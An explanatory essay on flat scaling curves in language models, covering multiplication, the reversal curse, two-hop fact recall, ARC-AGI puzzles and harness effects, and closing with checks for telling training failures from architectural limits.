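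The theorem about TC⁰ doesn't explain the failure, because threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. To see what a model has to learn, take 47 × 86. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and b₀, b₁. The running sum for column k of the answer is

Sₖ = (the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + ⌊Sₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

where the last term is the carry, found by dividing the previous column's sum by 10 and rounding down. The answer's digit is the last digit of Sₖ.

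| Column | Products | Carry | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 4042. Column 1 already depends on all four input digits and the carry. When both numbers have four digits, the middle column adds four products and depends on all eight digits. A model that answers directly has to find and combine these digits without writing down running sums.

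*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared ordinary training with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps in the training examples and gradually removes them. The researchers reverse-engineered a model trained by the second method and found that it had learned the long-range connections between digits that multiplication requires. A model given ordinary next-token training did not learn them.

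The researchers fixed this by adding a small term to the training objective that taught the model to make the running sum readable from its internal vectors. The model then learned to multiply without written steps. Since the same architecture succeeded with different training, the original failure was not an architectural ceiling, at least for numbers of the length tested. The result doesn't support the phase-change explanation either, because a larger model's score might still have stayed flat with ordinary training.

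*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the layout of the problem. In a line of text, digits that must be combined are far apart. When the preprint arranges the digit products in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. But the grid also appears to supply the digit products ready-made, and the network repeats the same local update many times, so the result doesn't show how much a better layout alone would help a transformer.

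## Facts that models cannot reverse or chain

A model can learn a fact and still fail to answer a simple question about it. GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models also often fail to combine two facts they can state separately, unless they can write out the first before using it. In early tests, neither weakness shrank as models grew.

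### Invented celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". They invented celebrities, so that no model could have read about them before. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time".

They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on three groups of 30 facts. In one group the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 wordings per order. The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 model scored as follows:

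| Order in training | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

Both scores in the last column are for the same architecture on the same task, naming a person from a description. Only the word order in the training data differed. A transformer of this size can therefore learn to go from a description to a name, so an architectural ceiling does not explain the score of zero.

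Other attempts to help the models also failed. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 still scored zero on reversed questions with about 40,000 training documents. Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters learned rules of the form "answer this question with this answer" and followed them more than 80 percent of the time. When the rules gave the answer before the question, the models scored below 7 percent.

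### No hidden progress

A model can improve while its exact-match score stays at zero, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to the correct name, given the description. They compared it with the probability of a random name from the training set, because a model that has only learned to output names will give both a higher probability.

The table averages the published log-probabilities over three seeds per size. A value of −10.5 means a probability of about 1 in 36,000.

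| GPT-3 parameters | Correct name | Random name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | −0.52 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | −0.57 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | −0.77 |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | −0.20 |

The correct name was no more probable than a random one at any model size. It was slightly less probable in 11 of the 12 runs, but no single difference was statistically significant. All the runs used the same 30 facts, so the pattern may come from the particular names in them.

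Wei and colleagues saw loss improve before accuracy did on BIG-bench tasks. No such early sign appeared here across a 500-fold increase in model size, but the test is fairly coarse. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.6 on a typical difference in log-probability, and tripling the probability of the correct name would add only 1.1, so a single run could miss an improvement of that size.

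### Why the link forms in one direction

A left-to-right model computes the probability of a text one token at a time, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. For a name A followed by a description B, the quantity that training increases is

log P(A, B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A)

The probability of the name given the description, P(A | B), doesn't appear in it. In the case of Daphne Barrington, training works like this:

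1. The model reads her name and gives a low probability to the words that follow, "the director of".
2. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's representation of her name carries more information about the film.
3. The model had to predict her name before it reached the description. Correcting that prediction makes her name more probable at the start of a sentence, but it doesn't tie the name to the film.
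4. No part of the loss depends on getting from the film to her name, so no adjustment strengthens that link.

In principle, the model could reverse the fact using Bayes' rule, P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B), because it can estimate every term on the right. But a forward pass computes the next token from whatever the weights associate with the film, without applying Bayes' rule.

Berglund and colleagues only sketch this account. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of it for a simplified model. After the model is trained on facts in one direction, the weights that would link them in the other direction are exactly zero, and the correct answer scores the same as every wrong one. This closely matches the measurements from GPT-3.

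If the account is right, a larger network receives the same one-way corrections, so for facts that appear in only one order, its score on reversed questions should stay flat at any size. Real training text gives many facts in both orders, which hides the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because word frequencies are so uneven that many facts are rare.

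The results for real celebrities fit this pattern. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts at each. They couldn't inspect GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid revealing personal details, but Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

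### What makes reversal work

After three solved examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed at least 97 percent of the facts placed in its prompt, with no change to the training data, objective or architecture. So the smallest model could already carry out a reversal, but its weights did not store the reverse link for it to recall.

**Changing the data** can supply that link. Golovneva and colleagues train a model on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. A reversed sentence would read "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". The model still predicts one token after another, but training also has it predict her name after the film's. This method did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

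Changing the training objective has a similar effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points, so Llama's size was not the obstacle.

**Changing the objective and the attention pattern together** is the approach of LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It trains by restoring hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. Sometimes the hidden tokens are the name and the visible ones are the description, so it practises both directions. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems:

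| Model | Asked for the next line | Asked for the previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's two scores are closer together mainly because it was much worse than Qwen2.5 at finding the next line. It beat Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points at finding the previous line, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. This is only modest evidence for the large advantage that the paper claims. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a stronger successor, acknowledges that LLaDA performed worse than good left-to-right models.

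These remedies may all work by making the model learn each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of masked training on four reversal benchmarks. Models learned to reverse facts only when training explicitly made them predict the item they would later have to name. The networks appeared to store the two directions as separate entries, so they seem not to have learned the general rule that "A is B" implies "B is A".

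The reversal curse is therefore a limit set by the training objective and the data together. A left-to-right model can overcome it if the training text states facts in both orders. Training a model to predict in both directions can also overcome it, even if the text contains only one order.

Models that reason at length may also be able to work around a missing link. To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, such a model could go through famous actors and recall each one's mother. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives some indirect support. It counts 98.2 percent of its test facts as stored in Gemini 3 Pro. The model could recall 74.3 percent of them without extended reasoning and 88.7 percent with it. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 92.6, 57.8 and 76.3 percent. These scores cover many kinds of question, so they don't show how much reasoning helps with reversed ones.

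### Combining two facts

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model must first recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between the two facts. If the model doesn't write out intermediate steps, it has to retrieve both facts, in order, in one forward pass.

Ofir Press and colleagues measured this difficulty as the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among two-step questions for which it knows both facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) summarise the finding in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* as a considerable gap that doesn't shrink as models get larger.

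A model's score can rise even when the gap stays constant. In an invented example, a small model knows both facts for 200 of 1,000 questions and answers 120 of those correctly, while a larger one knows both for 600 and answers 360 correctly. Each model misses 40 percent of the questions for which it knows both facts, so the gap is the same. The score on all 1,000 questions still rises from 12 to 36 percent, because the larger model knows more facts, though it is no better at combining them.

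Real facts are also hard to test with, because a model may have read the answer to the combined question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, just because her name and the country often appear together. The researchers therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

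In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by using invented people and cities. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 couples, they also trained the models to answer where a person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. For the remaining couples, the models recalled each fact separately and answered the combined question well when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they did not.

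As with reversed facts, there was no sign of hidden progress. Balesni and colleagues measured loss for two of the models and found it about the same for correct answers as for answers shuffled between questions. But the failure depended on how the models had met the facts:

- When both facts were in the same training document, or both were in the prompt, Llama 3 8B answered some combined questions correctly.
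- When one fact was invented and the other was real, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and that language's creator, it scored about 20 percent. It knew only about 65 percent of the real facts, which limited the score it could reach.

The second result shows that a model of this size can, at least sometimes, join separately learned facts in one forward pass. An experimenter who tested only pairs of invented facts could have mistaken the score of zero for an architectural ceiling.

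### Learning to combine after the data is memorised

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, which let them control every fact the models saw. The standard model had eight layers and learned 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities. Most of these facts also appeared in combined form, with about seven combined examples for each single fact, and they held back other combinations for testing.

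After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised its training data, but its score on new combinations had reached at most 9.2 percent. After roughly 50 times that many steps, the score was almost perfect. Such improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking.

Larger models needed fewer steps but learned the same things in the end. This difference in speed alone could create an apparent size threshold in an experiment that stopped every run after the same number of steps. More combined examples per fact also sped up learning, and with 18 per fact the model reached 96.7 percent before it had finished memorising.

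Wang and colleagues set aside 5 percent of the facts to appear only on their own, never in a combined example. Accuracy on combinations of these facts stayed at zero for 2 million steps.

The researchers found the cause by tracing the model's computation. The model looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needed a second copy, in the upper layers, of every fact that might come second. It didn't learn to store that copy for facts it had only seen alone, because doing so would not have helped it in training. When asked which of two people was older, the model could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, and it succeeded even with facts it had only seen alone.

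Wang and colleagues then made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, which gives both halves of the network the same stored facts. Accuracy rose slowly on facts that had appeared only on their own in training. Of the recall experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing an architectural limit, because changing the architecture helped when making the model larger had not. But more varied data would probably help too, because the standard model could use any fact that had appeared as the second step of a chain during training.

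### Longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the test to chains of three and four facts. Their model, the smallest version of GPT-2, learned invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Its size stayed the same while the number of training questions grew:

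| Training questions | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1 million | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2 million | – | – | 100% |

In the last column, increasing the data 50-fold barely changes the score, but a further doubling of the data raises it from 6.3 to 100 percent. This is a phase change that comes from adding data, with the architecture and parameter count held fixed.

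Models need so much data mainly because there are so many possible combinations. With 20 relations (teacher, instructor and so on), each extra fact in the chain multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of four facts. Teaching short chains before long ones also cut the number of questions needed for chains of four, from 2 million to 100,000. Larger versions of GPT-2, up to 770 million parameters, still needed a lot of data.

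Depth matters as well. The trained model found the bridges one after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues also prove that if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question, the number of layers L needed for the hardest chains of k facts satisfies

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

where p is the number of bits in each stored number, d is the network's width and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The bound grows in proportion to k, but it is very weak. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than 1.2 million facts. The layer-by-layer search in the trained model is better evidence that longer chains need more depth.

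### Reusing layers, and the latest models

A looped transformer reuses its layers, so it can look up the second fact in the same place as the first. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that looping helps but doesn't solve the problem. After the first pass, the network's internal state often identified the bridge almost perfectly, but in a different form from the one the network uses when it reads the bridge's name in text.

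Balesni and colleagues had suspected such a mismatch. If storage order were the only obstacle, facts scattered at random across the layers would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50 percent, far above what they saw. Llama still failed when they forced it to store the first fact in a lower layer than the second. Fu and colleagues' design passes the bridge into the next loop both as an internal state and as an ordinary token. It was almost perfectly accurate on artificial tasks and needed much less training.

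For frontier models, the evidence on two-step recall is mixed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them. Balesni and colleagues compared frontier models' accuracy on questions about real facts, with and without written steps, and saw signs that the difference may be narrowing with scale, though memorised answers could explain some of this. *Think Fast* reports that the best models of 2026 can reliably track data over five or six steps without a chain of thought. Two-step recall also requires a model to retrieve each fact from its weights, but the result suggests that current models have enough layers for more than two steps.

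## ARC puzzles: flat for years, then solved by another kind of scaling

Unlike reversing or chaining facts, solving the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) requires hardly any stored facts. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. In 2022 it was among the 45 BIG-bench tasks on which every model still scored at chance. At the end of 2024, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering solved most of the puzzles.

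### Working out a rule from examples

Each ARC puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might make objects fall as if pulled by gravity, or remove everything except the largest shape. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours.

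A language model usually receives the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Here is a small invented puzzle, with slashes between the rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 030 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 030 |
| Example 2 | 500 / 002 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 502 |
| Test | 040 / 700 / 000 | ? |

The coloured cells fall to the bottom row, so the answer is 000 / 000 / 740.

An answer counts only if every cell is right. Even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so random guessing scores practically zero. As with GPT-3's sums, this strict scoring may have hidden some early progress. But per-cell scores would also be hard to interpret, because in many puzzles most of the output just repeats the input.

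People don't find all the puzzles easy. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites two testers who scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles, but also a study in which crowd-workers averaged 64 percent on a public set.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which now runs the tests. The table gives scores on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The o1 score comes from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, and the others come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

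| Year | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | near 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 2024 | o1 | up to 32% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize later recalculated the costs at the prices of a related model, o3-pro. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

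Other kinds of software did better than language models for most of this period. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored 20 percent with program synthesis, which searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best score from any system was still around 34 percent in early 2024, although base language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. That figure looks too high if it starts from GPT-3, because ten thousand times GPT-3's training compute is about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than a thousand times what the largest PaLM model used.

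Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 percent that year. One of the successful methods was test-time training, which briefly trains a network on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

Chollet explains the language models' low scores by arguing that a model stores a huge number of small programs learned from text, and a prompt retrieves the one that fits best. This works well on familiar tasks, but an ARC puzzle requires the solver to combine known operations into a new program, and he argues that the GPT models had no way of doing this while answering. More pretraining (training on ordinary text) would give them more programs but not the ability to build new ones. After o3's success, he wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

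This claim is about one recipe, which he describes as training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data. A transformer trained differently, or given room to write out its reasoning, could solve the puzzles without contradicting him. He also wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything", but by "architecture" he seems to mean the whole system, including how it searches for an answer. OpenAI had disclosed no change to the network's structure.

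Nobody has tested the claim directly by training GPT-4's design with, say, a thousand times more compute and asking it for immediate answers. Chollet inferred it from a nearly flat curve and from his theory of how these models work. Guessing can't explain GPT-4o's 5 percent, so a supporter of the phase-change explanation could have taken that score as the start of a rise.

### Spending compute on each question

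OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training adjusts its weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model can learn to try an idea, test it and start again if it fails. On the falling-cells puzzle, it could test the rule that every object moves down one row, find that the first example contradicts it, and try moving objects to the bottom instead.

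This uses a different kind of compute from training a larger model. A model with N parameters that processes T tokens for a question uses roughly

test-time compute ≈ 2 × N × T

operations. A developer can raise T while N and the amount of training text stay the same. A scaling curve that plots immediate answers against N therefore can't show what would happen if T increased.

o3 generated far more tokens per puzzle than the perhaps 200 a model needs if it only prints a 10-by-10 grid. ARC Prize's totals for 100 puzzles work out at about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 57 million in the more expensive one. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the difference came from making many more attempts.

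The higher setting used about 170 times as much compute and added 12 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that other models' scores also typically level off as thinking time increases.

More attempts help only if the system can pick out a right one. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, 1,024 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer, but about 1,014 will be wrong. Chollet suspected that an evaluator model guided o3's choices, though he called his account of how o3 works speculative.

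### What o3's success meant

Chollet interprets o3 as a program search. In his view, each chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, and o3 tries many of them until one fits the puzzle. This would let o3 recombine knowledge, which he thought earlier models couldn't do. One weakness he sees is that a program in ordinary language can't be run to check its result, so another model has to judge it. Another is that o3, he believed, depended on reasoning examples labelled by experts.

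On a simpler interpretation, o3 was a language model that had learned to write useful reasoning, with no separate search procedure. It scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle, so most of its success didn't depend on choosing among a thousand attempts. Writing out steps also lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute more, as the theory of parity and state tracking shows. The earlier limit would then have come from requiring immediate answers and from training that gave models little practice at reasoning.

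Another objection is that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, as it told ARC Prize. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't say how much the practice helped. The test used different puzzles, but practice on the format could still raise the score. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 therefore came with at least three changes: reinforcement learning, much more computation per question, and practice on ARC puzzles.

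Chollet says brute force does not fully explain the result, despite the high cost. He notes that simple brute-force search had reached at most about 50 percent.

### A second flat stretch

In 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. The set included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30 percent on it, and in May 2025 the public release of o3 scored 3.0 percent. OpenAI confirmed that this release was a different model from the preview, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

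This low score lasted much less time. ARC Prize recorded a winning score of 24 percent in the 2025 competition, at 20 cents per puzzle. GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0 percent in September 2026, according to the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and ARC Prize lists the same score. Its successor, GPT-6.2, reached 95.8 percent in November. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that an open-source competition entry had scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles.

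Small models have improved too. ARC Prize lists Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with about 27 billion parameters, at 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters, so a lack of parameters can't be why GPT-3 scored zero.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a completed level:

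level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The score can't exceed 1, and later levels count for more. A model that needs five times as many actions as the human reference gets 4 percent for the level, so it can complete levels inefficiently and still get a total near zero.

The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37 percent at release. A revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) raised that figure to 0.50 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring formula only partly explains these low scores. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by two slightly later models and found that the models often misunderstood the games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered how to rotate a container and how to pour paint from it, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook another game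 for the arcade game Breakout.

Scores then rose within a few months, partly because testers changed the software around the models. This software, called a harness, sends the state of the game to the model and returns the model's chosen action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions:

- The **Standard harness** is the same for every company's models. A model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.
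- The **Provider Adapter harness** uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts older material when the conversation gets long.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
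| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal. ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent, but the score is too high to be the Standard result. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, compared with Sol's 7.8 percent.

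The gap between Astra's two scores can't come from its architecture or parameters, because both tests used the same model. Written reasoning helps later moves only if the model can still read it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the reasoning and compacting old material raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

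According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings of this kind if every customer can use them, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. With a handmade harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness was designed for and zero on an unfamiliar one.

Astra's results also show that a model's reasoning setting is a poor measure of its test-time compute. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness. That run cost $23,457, more than any other Astra run on the same harness, so the model was still processing a great deal of text. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent at "none" and only 17.5 percent at "low".

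### Neither original explanation fits well

Under the phase-change explanation, a larger version of the same kind of model would eventually solve the puzzles. Scores rose sharply with new training and far more computation per question, so the rise isn't evidence for a threshold in parameters. Larger size may still have contributed. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to improvements in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and hasn't disclosed how many parameters its recent models have. A small model like Qwen3.8-27B may also have benefited from training on text that larger models produced.

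Results from a small transformer count against the idea that transformers can't do the task. Cognizant trained one with only 75 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-3 model, and reports that it solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It learned only from ARC data, so it wasn't a general-purpose model, and it scored only about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant also changed the usual design by giving the network a representation of the grid's two dimensions, which may account for part of its success. Language models that read a grid as a line of text have to work out which cells lie above one another.

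The evidence against an architectural ceiling is less direct for the frontier models, because their developers don't publish the full designs. The models are probably still transformers or close relatives, but one of them could use a new kind of layer that caused its gains, and outsiders wouldn't know. A single secret design is an unlikely explanation, though, because models from several companies improved.

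### How much practice helped

The role of training data is just as uncertain. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, reports that models used the correct ARC colours even when the prompt hadn't mentioned them. They had probably learned which digit stands for which colour from ARC puzzles in their training data. Practice on thousands of similar puzzles could make an unfamiliar rule much easier to find, even if the models hadn't memorised the private answers.

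The same question arises for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

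## How to tell the two explanations apart

In all eight cases, the score stayed at or near the guessing level as models grew, but the changes that finally raised it differed.

| Task | What was flat | First diagnosis | What moved the curve | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context | GPT-3 at every size | Left-to-right design and training objective | More parameters and training; fine-tuning; a mixed objective helped a little | How much of the gain is topic matching |
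| BIG-bench | 87 tasks before PaLM | Candidates for later emergence | Parameters and probably data for about half; written steps for several others | Whether larger models could do the rest with immediate answers |
| Addition and word unscrambling | Smaller GPT-3 models | Abrupt emergence with size | Parameters; partial credit; single-digit tokens; written steps | Whether the tokeniser explains unscrambling |
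| MMLU exams | OPT and Pythia (mathematics) | A capability ceiling | In other transformers, more text at the same size, or scoring the answer's text | Whether the mathematics scores would rise too |
| Skills in small trained models | Rare tasks and hard-to-find patterns | Too few parameters | More frequent examples; new seeds; guided attention; another architecture | Whether the same causes hold back frontier models |
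| Parity and state tracking | Long inputs at fixed depth | An architectural limit, with proofs | More layers; written steps; recurrence | How near training comes to what the weights could do |
| Reversed and chained facts | Every size tested | A failure that scale doesn't fix | Facts in both orders; two-way objectives; more combined examples; shared layers | Whether frontier models combine facts or recall whole answers |
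| ARC puzzles | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | No means of building new programs while answering | Reinforcement learning; more computation per question; practice on puzzles | How much each contributed |

Extra parameters clearly helped in the first three rows. In most of the others, researchers raised the score without a larger model, by changing the data, the training or the way the model answers. The table can't show how often a flat curve is a true ceiling, because it includes only cases where somebody later found out what was wrong. It does suggest an order for testing a new flat curve, starting with the checks that take the least work, since they may show that the curve was never flat.

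### Checks on existing models

A test with too few questions will look flat even while models improve. To have an even chance of seeing a gain of δ over a guessing level g, at two standard errors, a tester needs about

n = 4 × g × (1 − g) / δ²

questions. For a gain of 2 points on a four-choice test, that is 1,875 questions. With the 250 questions that Marín used for OPT and Pythia, the true gain would have to be about 5.5 points.

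The tester should also read the answers. If a model always picks the same letter, or replies in a form the scoring program rejects, the tester should try a different answer format before interpreting the score. If the score then rises above chance, neither explanation is needed. A new format can also inflate the score. When the score depends on which option's text is most probable, a model may beat chance by assigning higher probability to common phrases, so the tester should repeat the test with the questions removed.

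If the score is still flat, the next things to check are the losses on right and wrong answers, or the very low pass rates that PassUntil measures by repeated sampling. A gap between the losses that widens with model size, or a pass rate that climbs, favours the phase-change explanation. The ceiling explanation predicts no change in either measure, but seeing none is weak evidence for it. For example, models tested on reversed facts showed no hidden progress across a 500-fold range of sizes, yet changing the training data was enough to fix the failure.

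Signs of progress can be false too, but some do help forecast a skill. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) trained small transformers on invented languages and tracked induction, the skill of continuing a repeated passage by looking up what followed last time. Induction relies on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms before the skill appears. Across 30 runs with different random seeds, when the head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, typically 975 training steps in advance. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

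Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, and trained ten models in conditions where induction could not develop. The warning sign appeared in all ten. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed these false alarms. This is a single-author preprint about very small models, but the problem is general, because a network can learn one part of a skill and never learn the rest.

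### Tests that need new training runs

If the network is small enough to train many times, the next step is to train it with several random seeds. If even one run succeeds, the other runs failed because of training. If every run fails, a limit at that size is more likely, but the evidence is convincing only after many runs. After 20 failures in 20 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

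All the seeds may also share the same bad settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) varied hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent in models with 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations will therefore miss that range 72 percent of the time with the smaller models and 27 percent of the time with the larger ones. The researchers could not see the usual smooth relation between size and loss when they used only four combinations per size, but they recovered it accurately with 256.

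They measured loss, not task scores, but poor tuning could also affect a task's scaling curve in two ways. It may keep small models at guessing level on a task they could have learned. It may also make a larger model's success look like an effect of size when that model was only easier to tune.

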